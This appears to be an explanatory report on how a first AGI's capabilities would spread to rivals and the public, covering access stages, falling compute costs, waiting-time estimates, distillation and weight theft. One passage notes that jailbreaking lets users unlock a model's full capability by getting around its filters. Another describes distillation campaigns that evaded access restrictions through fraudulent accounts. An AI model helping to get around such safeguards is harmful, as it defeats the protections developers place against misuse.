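# How advanced AI would spread from a first AGI to the public: pace, uncertainty and social consequences

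## What it means for an AI capability to spread

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. If one organisation builds the first such system, who has it next and when depends partly on what counts as having it. Someone might read what the system produces, rent its services by the hour or own a copy, and these give very different powers.

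An AI model consists mainly of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine what it produces from a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers using huge amounts of data until the model performs well, and it is slow and expensive. Running the model means computing its reply to a request, at a small cost each time. Both take computing power, or "compute", which means specialised chips and the electricity to run them. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone who copies it gets the model without paying for its training, but still has to pay to run it.

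### Why the first AGI may have no date

The definition above is one of several in use. Benjamin Todd compares four prominent ones in *Do we already have AGI?*. Researchers at Google DeepMind require an AI system to match the median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's definition covers "nearly all" cognitive tasks, and OpenAI's covers most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts the test batteries psychologists use on people and scores an AI system from 0 to 100 percent, where 100 means the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Todd points out that the range of tasks and the level of skill are both continuous, so any threshold is ultimately arbitrary, though the human level is a natural choice.

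The choice of definition matters because AI abilities don't all improve at the same rate. Helen Toner, who writes on AI policy, calls AI capabilities "highly jagged" and expects big gaps between the dates when AI meets different definitions of AGI. By her count, serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

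Even with an agreed list of abilities, the date depends on how one adds them up. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the choice explicit with a generalised mean. For scores $x_1, \dots, x_n$ on $n$ abilities,

$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, in which a strength makes up for a weakness. As $p$ falls, weak areas count for more. A hypothetical system that scores 100 percent on nine abilities and 10 percent on the tenth, say long-term memory, would score 91 percent overall at $p = 1$, about 79 percent as $p$ approaches 0, and about 53 percent at $p = -1$. With a pass mark of 90 percent, only the first score would qualify it as an AGI, and its memory might take years to improve enough for it to pass under all three calculations. Requiring 100 percent on every ability would remove the dispute about weighting,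 but the date of AGI would then depend entirely on when the slowest ability reached 100 percent.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed. Astra's results were uneven. It scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 57.9 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line computing tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments,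 it scored 62.7 percent with the standard setup and 99.9 percent with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize, the group behind that test, saw meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", as ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reported.

Secrecy makes the first AGI even harder to date. The first AGI is the first such system anywhere, public or not, and developers use their models before they sell them. Outsiders can date a system from its release or its published results, but both come after the developer has started using it. On 1 August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described ten results in mathematics and computer science that OpenAI had obtained from "an internal version of Astra", a month before customers could use the model. Within days of the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit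 controversy* (2026), OpenAI announced that another internal model, "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time.

People will probably disagree about when the first AGI arrived, but researchers can still measure how long it takes to spread. If they apply the same test to the leader and a follower, they can measure the gap between them even if the pass mark is arbitrary, although a different test may give a different gap. Particular skills are also easier to date than AGI as a whole. Toner and Todd both recommend talking about specific milestones, such as the full automation of AI research, and most of the usable evidence on spread concerns these narrower skills.

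### Diffusion, adoption and the spread of outputs

Capability diffusion is the growth in the number of actors (people, companies or states) who can use a given capability. Adoption comes later, when actors who have access start using the capability regularly. For example, a law firm can have accounts on the best available model for a year before its lawyers rely on it.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) builds this distinction into a causal chain that runs from development through diffusion and use to an initial harm and its wider impact. In its main example, a criminal uses a new model to write spear-phishing messages, which are fraudulent emails tailored to the recipient. Diffusion has happened once the model is available to the criminal, and use begins when the criminal has it write the emails. The initial harm occurs if someone falls for one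 and the criminal gets into a company's files. The wider impact might be the sale of those files to a hostile state. Society can intervene at each link, but a measure that works at one may do nothing at another. For example, training staff to recognize phishing doesn't change how many people have access to the model.

An AI system's outputs can spread without the system itself. A proof, a drug design or a piece of software can be sent around the world in a day while the system that made it stays where it is. If someone publishes a working attack on a flaw in a widely used program, anyone can exploit that flaw until somebody repairs it, but they don't gain the ability to find the next one. For many purposes people need only the output, as when a patient needs a medicine but not the model that designed it.

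### Five stages of access

A capability can be available on very different terms, and it helps to divide the range from secrecy to ubiquity into five access stages.

| Access stage | Who can use the system | Who can stop them | Can anyone reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's own staff, and the AI agents they run | The developer, or a government with authority over it | Yes |
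| Managed access | Vetted people or organisations, on the developer's terms | The developer, user by user | Yes, while the weights stay on machines the developer controls |
| Public hosted access | Anyone with an account, wherever the provider offers the service | The provider, which can monitor, limit or withdraw the model | Yes, though users keep what they have already made |
| Open weights | Anyone who can buy or rent enough computing power | Nobody can recall the copies; suppliers of computing power can refuse particular customers | No |
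| Cheap local use | Anyone with an ordinary computer | In practice, nobody | No |

The biggest step is from hosted access to open weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the difference in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* A developer that keeps its weights private can detect misuse, improve its safeguards, ban users and withdraw a model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these controls, because people can strip out the safeguards and copy the model to machines that nobody monitors. Many users want the developer to have less control, so that they can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their own tasks and build on something that no provider can change or discontinue.

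GPT-6 Astra went through the early stages quickly. It was in internal use by the start of August 2026, and on 3 September OpenAI opened it to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days. Anthropic also released its Mythos models in stages that year. But a developer can skip stages, and it can also lose control of them if it gives vetted users a file they can copy instead of a login. In 2023 Meta gave researchers its Llama model on request, and Bernardi and colleagues note that copies were online a week later.

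These stages describe the spread of a capability, which several models may have. On AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from four months earlier. Anthropic could still have withdrawn Opus 4.6 then, but the skills would have remained available to anyone who downloaded GLM-5.2. In practice, a developer can no longer reverse a release once someone else publishes an equivalent model.

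### Hard cases

Suppose hospitals, schools and ministries in a country with no AGI developer of its own all rent the system from a foreign firm. The capability has spread to them in the sense that they can use it, but the firm, or the government it answers to, could cut them off overnight. We therefore need to count the actors who can use a capability today separately from those who could keep using it against the provider's wishes. The renting country may add fifty million people to the first count and nobody to the second. Current access is what matters to a patient who wants a diagnosis this afternoon, but a defence ministry would care much more about whether it could keep using the system if the provider objected.

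A downloadable model that needs a data centre is nearly the opposite case. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fills two terabytes of memory, the capacity of twenty-five 80-gigabyte chips. Compression can shrink the model, but not enough to fit it on a household laptop. Such a model is at the open-weights stage but well short of cheap local use. Few people can run it themselves, though many can pay a hosting company to do so, and the price per job may be low. AISI tested models on a simulated attack against a company network and estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, both open-weight models, compared with roughly $85 with closed models from Anthropic. The original developer has no say over any of this. A hosting company can turn a customer away, but the customer can try another, so only someone with influence over most of the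 suitable hardware could close off access.

A developer may release a public model that is weaker than the one it uses internally. OpenAI kept Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, so one product name covered two stages, managed access for those capabilities and public hosted access for the rest. It therefore makes sense to classify each capability by the stage at which people can use it, whatever the product is called. If a laboratory had AGI but sold a reduced version that fell short of skilled people at most cognitive work, AGI would still be at the stage of internal use, even if the advertising suggested otherwise. The method of weakening the public version also matters, because users can't unlock an ability that a smaller model lacks, but they can gain the full capability of a larger model by getting around its filters. Bernardi and colleagues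 report that such techniques, known as jailbreaking, defeat many existing safeguards.

The last case comes from pure mathematics. In early December 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, along with six papers that it attributes to an internal model. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous deformation must also match it smoothly, without creases or corners in the correspondence. An "exotic" sphere matches continuously but not smoothly, and a single one is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the disproof establishes the existence of one such sphere in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Specialists have only begun to examine the papers' wider claims,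 including that infinitely many exotic spheres exist. Anyone can download the papers and the proof, but the model has no public name and no outside users.

By the definitions above, the outputs have spread completely without the capability spreading at all. A topologist outside OpenAI can check the theorem and build on it, but cannot give the model another problem. The separation isn't complete, because people can learn methods from the outputs. The lead paper argues that a tool derived from Khovanov homology, a technique in topology, can tell exotic spheres from the ordinary one, and mathematicians who study the argument may be able to apply the method elsewhere. Rival developers can also learn from published outputs and train their own models on them. Still, a method for one family of problems is a small fraction of what the model can do, and only OpenAI decides what it works on next.

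Three questions follow for AGI. The first is whether the capability spreads beyond its first holder at all, or whether one organisation can keep it and share only its products. The second is how long the lag is if it does spread, where lag means the time between one actor or access stage reaching a capability and another reaching it. The third is who receives it, since rival laboratories, governments, ordinary companies and the public may gain access at different stages. For example, a capability could reach every major laboratory within a year but remain closed to everyone else for a decade.

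## Why the same capability gets cheaper every year

Even if the first developer of AGI published nothing, sold nothing and had nothing stolen, rivals could still try to build an equivalent system, and the cost of doing so would probably fall every year. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 percent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of how falling costs let actors with less and less money acquire a capability. The basic model covers only actors who train their own systems, though distillation (training on another model's outputs) or theft may be quicker.

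### From dollars to performance

A developer's money buys a certain number of arithmetic operations, and training turns those operations into a model that performs at a certain level. Pilz and colleagues write the two steps as functions, one inside the other:

$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

- $i$ is the investment in training compute, in dollars.
- $b$ is the compute budget, the number of operations that the investment buys.
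- $p$ is the performance of the finished model on a direct measure, such as its error in predicting text it has not seen.
- $f_h$ is hardware price performance, which converts dollars into operations.
- $f_a$ is algorithmic efficiency, which converts operations into performance.

The two conversions together make up compute efficiency, meaning how much AI performance a given spending on training computation buys.

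The same capability gets cheaper because a dollar buys more computation each year and training takes less of it. Between 2006 and 2021, the number of operations per second that a dollar's worth of AI chips could perform doubled about every two years, or grew by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) per year. Researchers also found ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. In image recognition, the number of operations needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The two gains multiply, so if a dollar buys 1.41 times as many operations as last year and the same result takes a sixth as many, the cost has fallen by a factor of about 8.5.

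Performance in this sense rises smoothly, but what people can do with a model may change suddenly. Pilz and colleagues therefore treat a capability as something a model gains when $p$ crosses a threshold. AGI would be one such threshold, or a cluster of them, because AI abilities develop unevenly.

### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Greater compute efficiency makes a fixed level of performance cost less each year, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). It also lets a fixed budget buy more performance each year, so the biggest spenders reach levels that nobody had reached before (the performance effect).

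Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with three actors whose budgets stay constant. At first, none of them can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investor can do so first, then a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. By then the large investor has models far better than the one that first had Capability X, so the individual may still be as far behind as before.

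In practice, the leaders' budgets also grow. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. This growth widens the gap between the leaders and anyone who can't raise money as quickly, but it doesn't make an old capability any harder for others to reach.

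The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves performance on that task by almost nothing. Some ceilings are technical, because nothing more can be learned from the data. Others are practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that responds to a fixed list of commands gains nothing from understanding rarer words. Once the leader reaches a ceiling, the access effect continues and followers can catch up.

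Improvements in AGI would probably stop producing better results in some kinds of work but not in others. A follower's system might handle a routine insurance claim as well as the leader's newest system. In trading or litigation, where the gain comes from beating an opponent, Pilz and colleagues expect even a small lead to bring outsized rewards. They add that a leader can keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example by building its models into products that people already use.

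### How long a follower has to wait

The access effect leads to a simple formula for the delay. Let $C$ be what the first developer spent on training, $B$ what a follower can spend, and $g$ the factor by which the cost of the same capability falls each year. After $t$ years the cost is $C/g^t$. The follower can afford it at the time $T$ when $C/g^T = B$, and taking logarithms gives

$$T = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln(g)}$$

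Suppose the first AGI cost $1 billion to train and a follower has $10 million. The cost has to fall a hundredfold before the follower can afford it. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and hardware improves 1.41-fold, $g$ is about 8.5 and the wait, $T$, is $4.61/2.14$, or about 2.2 years. If algorithms improve only threefold a year, $g$ is about 4.2 and the wait is about 3.2 years.

A follower with a growing budget will wait less. If the budget doubles every year, the ratio of cost to budget falls by a factor of $2g$ a year instead of $g$. In the sixfold case, this cuts the wait to about 1.6 years.

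The wait depends only weakly on the first AGI's cost because of the logarithm. At $g = 8.5$, doubling $C$ to $2 billion adds about four months. Each tenfold cut in the follower's budget adds 1.1 years, so a follower with $10,000 would wait about 5.4 years. Changes in $g$ matter much more. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware got cheaper, the follower with $10 million would wait about 13 years.

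The formula gives the date when a follower could afford the training run, assuming it knows how to do one. It leaves out the time the run takes, the engineers, and the failed experiments that precede a successful run. Those experiments can be a large part of the total cost, and a follower that has to repeat them needs a bigger budget than $B$.

### How fast algorithms are improving

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis of models from 2012 to 2023. It covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

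Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at the sixfold rate. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, which let them compare models that had never taken the same test. They then fitted the equation

$$S = k \ln F + q$$

where $S$ is a model's capability score, $F$ is the number of operations in its training, $k$ is the value of extra compute and $q$ is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate $k$ they compared models of different sizes within the same family, since the models in a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, $q$ rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about six, each year.

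By the same equation, a leader with a training budget 100 times larger than a rival's scores about 0.77 points higher on this scale, somewhat more than the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. That gap never closes if both budgets stay constant and both developers have the same algorithms.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had only three model families to work with, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models each. Llama 2 implies fourfold progress a year and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range runs from no progress to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold. They also assumed that algorithms improve at the same rate for small and large training runs, but lacked the data to check this.

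MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, for models from 2023 to 2025. It includes post-training, the later phases that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or problem-solver, and it tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. Estimates like this depend heavily on the starting point. If the first model to reach some level was trained wastefully, as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 seem to have been, the next one will look like a huge advance. That is a good reason to doubt 60-fold as a general rate of progress. But a rate of this kind may be the right one for estimating how long a follower would take to catch up, because a developer rushing to build the first AGI might also use compute wastefully and leave easy efficiency gains for whoever comes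 next.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. By comparison, Our World in Data's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, its highest for any model, is about $9.4 \times 10^{26}$.

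According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Kaplan's colleague Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute used to train Claude, and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anthropic said that most of that year's Claude models used less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, a limit that includes post-training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) noted. Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. The disclosure supports the view that algorithms are improving quickly, but an upper limit on compute is not enough to calculate a yearly rate.

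The rate may also be rising. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If two years of algorithmic gains now arrive in one, a sixfold yearly gain becomes 36-fold, and the wait in the example falls to about 1.2 years.

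That calculation assumes that followers get the same gains as Anthropic, which is doubtful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Pilz and colleagues had already observed that developers were publishing less: OpenAI described GPT-2's design and data in 2019 but almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023. Secret improvements raise the leader's compute efficiency immediately, but reach others only when employees change jobs, information leaks or someone rediscovers the idea.

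Rediscovery takes compute too. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models software progress as proportional to (labour)$^{0.55}$ × (research compute)$^{0.45}$. In that model, a follower with as many researchers as the leader but a hundredth of the research compute would progress about an eighth as fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also ties algorithmic progress to investment in compute. If that link holds, slower growth in computing power would reduce $g$ for everyone.

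Small followers may also gain less from an algorithm they know about. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A design that saves only 10 percent in a run of $10^{20}$ operations might make a run of $10^{25}$ four times as efficient, so a laboratory limited to the smaller run would gain little from it.

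The table shows what the published rates imply for a follower that has a hundredth of the leader's budget and can use every improvement, if hardware keeps improving 1.41-fold a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | $g$ | Wait with a fixed budget | Wait if the budget doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 4.2 | 3.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 8.5 | 2.2 years | 1.6 years |
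| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 12.7 | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |
| 16× | MIRI, low estimate | 22.6 | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, high estimate | 84.9 | 1.0 year | 0.9 years |

Estimates of algorithmic progress that differ twentyfold therefore imply waits that differ about threefold. One to three years seems a reasonable range for a follower that keeps up with the leading methods. A follower without access to those methods could wait much longer, and no published estimate of $g$ covers that case.

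### What it costs to run a model

Running costs, which recur with every job, have also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used prices from April 2024 to late 2025 to calculate the cost of running a whole test on each model. This matters because a newer model may cost less per word but write many more words while it reasons. The price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, the paper looked at open-weight models, which sellers can't mark up very far because any company can host them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about threefold a year.

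Prices fell fastest for the highest levels of performance. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the price of scoring in the highest band fell 31-fold a year, compared with only 1.7-fold for the lowest band. More recent work by the research group Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology (summarised in Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

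Eventually some models become small enough to run at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card priced under $2,500 could run models as good as the best in the world 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model released in July 2025, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond, close to the 75 percent that OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. Epoch AI warned that developers often tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The figure for home computers is now more than a year old, because Epoch AI's later measurements, listed in *Open-weight models*, compare downloadable models in general with closed ones.

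These 6 to 12 months are much shorter than the 5.4 years that someone with $10,000 would wait in the earlier example, because the owner of the graphics card doesn't train anything. Another organisation pays for the training and gives away the result. The short lag depends on organisations continuing to publish good small models, and on whether AGI can fit into one. The models in Epoch AI's comparison had at most about 33 billion parameters. If AGI needs a trillion, home users will have to wait for better compression or hardware with much more memory, however cheap training becomes.

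### If the first AGI is expensive to use

The waiting-time formula could be irrelevant if an early AGI needs a huge amount of computation for every task. A rival might then be able to train or download an equivalent system but still be unable to afford to use it much.

Recent experience gives this objection some support. Developers now get better results by having models reason at length before they answer. This shifts part of the cost from training to use, which may explain some of the measured fall in training costs. Gundlach and colleagues also found that, although the price of reaching any given score fell, the cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose because the newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. Running some of these models on one set of software-engineering problems cost thousands of dollars. The first AGI will by definition be a frontier model, so it may well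 be expensive to run.

Suppose a job costs $10,000 in computation on the first AGI and a skilled person would do it for $100. The running cost has to fall a hundredfold before the AGI is competitive. This takes 2.0 to 2.9 years at the five- to tenfold yearly declines that Gundlach and colleagues measured, or 4.2 years at the threefold rate for algorithms alone. Training costs fall during the same years, so a follower that could afford the training run after 2.2 years might have to wait a few more months, or two more years in the slow case, before ordinary use made financial sense.

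High running costs would also change who benefits in the meantime. A drug company might pay $10,000 for a job that saves it a year of laboratory work, but a village clinic could not afford to. The total supply of computing power would also limit how many agents could run. Stewart reports an upper-bound estimate from Epoch AI that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If each agent needed a thousand times as much computation, the same chips could support about two million, and most of those agents would belong to whoever owned the most chips.

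But the first AGI might not be so costly to run. Frontier models already do some skilled work cheaply. For example, AISI's simulated network attack cost roughly $85. A rival with a somewhat weaker model can also make up part of the difference by running it for much longer, because test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the computation spent on answering. A government that could not yet afford to train a full equivalent might therefore match the leader on the few problems it cared about most, at a price per problem that no ordinary customer would pay.

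## How rivals acquire a capability they did not invent

The waiting times above assume that a follower knows how to train the system as soon as it can pay for the training. But it has to acquire that knowledge, or the finished model. A diffusion mechanism is the final step by which one actor obtains something that another already has, such as a trained model, its code, a dataset or an algorithm. Downloading a file and training a replica are both mechanisms. Buying chips makes some mechanisms much easier but isn't one itself, because the chips contain nothing of the leader's. Independent rediscovery doesn't quite fit the definition, since nothing passes between the two actors, but the follower ends up with the same capability.

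### Working out how it was done

A follower that rediscovers a method entirely alone has to fund all the experiments itself. How long this takes depends on how close it already was to the method. Cases like this are hard to find because the leader usually announces its result. Rivals then stop worrying that the approach is a dead end and find it easier to raise money for it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the barrier that Roger Bannister broke in 1954 and other runners broke soon afterwards.

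One example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months. Their version scored 80.3 percent on a measure of structural accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90.2 percent. The other is OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before it answers. Several laboratories built their own reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks. In both cases the followers knew that the method worked and had some hints about it.

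A published method also gives rivals the explanation, but everyone gets it at once, including the leader. Papers also tend to leave out the training data and the many settings that took months of trial and error to find. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for the training run, while the leader moved further ahead. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has evidently not spared them the work of finding out what works.

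Employees who move to a rival take unwritten knowledge, including which experiments failed. They can be useful within weeks, although one person rarely knows the whole method and the new employer still needs the chips to use it. Researchers have moved from OpenAI to smaller laboratories such as France's Mistral AI, but the richest laboratories also hire from everyone else. A junior researcher earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer.

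Epoch AI doubts that any of this is enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because knowledge flows in both directions. If two laboratories learn the same trick, the one with ten times the compute keeps that advantage.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a follower writes many tasks, collects the model's answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It can also use the stronger model to grade the attempts of the model it is training, or to invent new practice tasks. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

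The follower gets examples of good work, but not the weights or methods that produced them. The follower still needs a reasonably capable model to start from and enough chips to train it. A fairly small amount of data can make a large difference. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), to distil its R1 reasoning model into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

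| Model | Parameters in use at once | MATH (competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but lost more than half of R1's score on the science questions, which require much more factual knowledge. Distilled models may also do well on popular tests and worse elsewhere. Reasoning in unfamiliar settings usually requires reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own successes and failures, and another model's answers can't fully replace that practice.

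Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further across a broad range of skills, and much further on a narrow one. Under the waiting-time formula, if costs fall 8.5-fold a year, a follower with a fivefold saving would reach the capability about nine months sooner. That saving wouldn't close a tenfold gap in compute.

US developers and officials describe a much larger effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, the NSA,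 CISA and FBI named the three firms Anthropic accused, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The advisory describes distillation as the "critical core" of the firms' model development, not a supplement to it.

China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to self-reliance (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

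The accusers have published a lot of evidence that the campaigns took place but very little about how much they helped. Anthropic attributed only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. At 10,000 tokens each, the length Epoch AI assumes for MiniMax's exchanges, that is 1.5 billion tokens, less than DeepSeek used to distil its own R1. MiniMax's share would come to at least 100 billion tokens, which could have improved a model considerably. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after R1, so they can only have contributed to later versions. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it competes with these firms and campaigns for export controls on chips.

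The campaigns have grown since then. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic linked more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Anthropic said that by October, early results showed new safeguards had cut distillers' data by 90 to 99 percent. That may not be enough to stop them, because a campaign that would have collected 100 billion tokens would still get between 1 and 10 billion, and DeepSeek needed only 4 billion for its distilled models. The remaining data would probably be less useful, though, because the safeguards also reduced how much reasoning outsiders could extract.

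A follower can distil a leader's models to catch up and then add its own discoveries, which is easier from just behind the leader than from far behind. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese firms distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". Getting ahead would be hard for a firm that only distilled, but a firm that distils can also do its own research.

### Stolen weights and published weights

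A rival that steals a model's weights gets the whole capability at once and needs only the chips to run it. But the weights don't contain instructions for building a successor, so the rival falls behind again as the original developer improves its model, unless it steals the next one or learns to make its own.

Published assessments suggest that developers can stop most criminals from stealing model weights but might not stop a determined state. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research institute RAND, concluded that security against the most capable attackers would need much more investment over several years. Anthropic designed the security standard it adopted in May 2025 to resist sophisticated non-state attackers, not the best-resourced states. Developers have had time to improve their defences since then, but AI has also made attackers more capable. A theft could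 also stay secret for years, so the absence of a known case involving a frontier model is only weak evidence that the defences work.

When a developer chooses to release a model's weights, anyone can download them. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. This route depends on some capable developer continuing to release its weights, and developers do change their policies. Meta argued for open models in 2024 but later planned closed ones, while the Chinese company Baidu moved from closed to open models after DeepSeek published R1. Alibaba publishes most of its models but keeps the best ones closed.

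These routes also combine. If a follower distils a closed model and then publishes its own weights, people who never dealt with the original developer can use some of what that developer built.

### What holds followers back

Secrecy is the easiest way for a developer to slow its rivals. The developer can stop publishing, hide its models' reasoning and limit what each employee knows. But secrecy also slows the developer's own work, because researchers who can't discuss it with one another take longer to solve problems.

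Skilled people are scarce everywhere, but less scarce in China than salaries might suggest. In 2025, 41 percent of a sample of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, according to EconoTimes. But few of them have run a frontier training project, and that experience is hard to get outside a handful of companies.

A lack of private data can also hold a follower back. Records of what people ask an AI system to do, and whether they accept the result, help a developer choose realistic training tasks. The Caixin news report *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) describes Anthropic's allegation that Chinese laboratories passed their own users' data to Claude for distillation. If the allegation is true, those laboratories already had plenty of realistic requests and wanted better answers to them.

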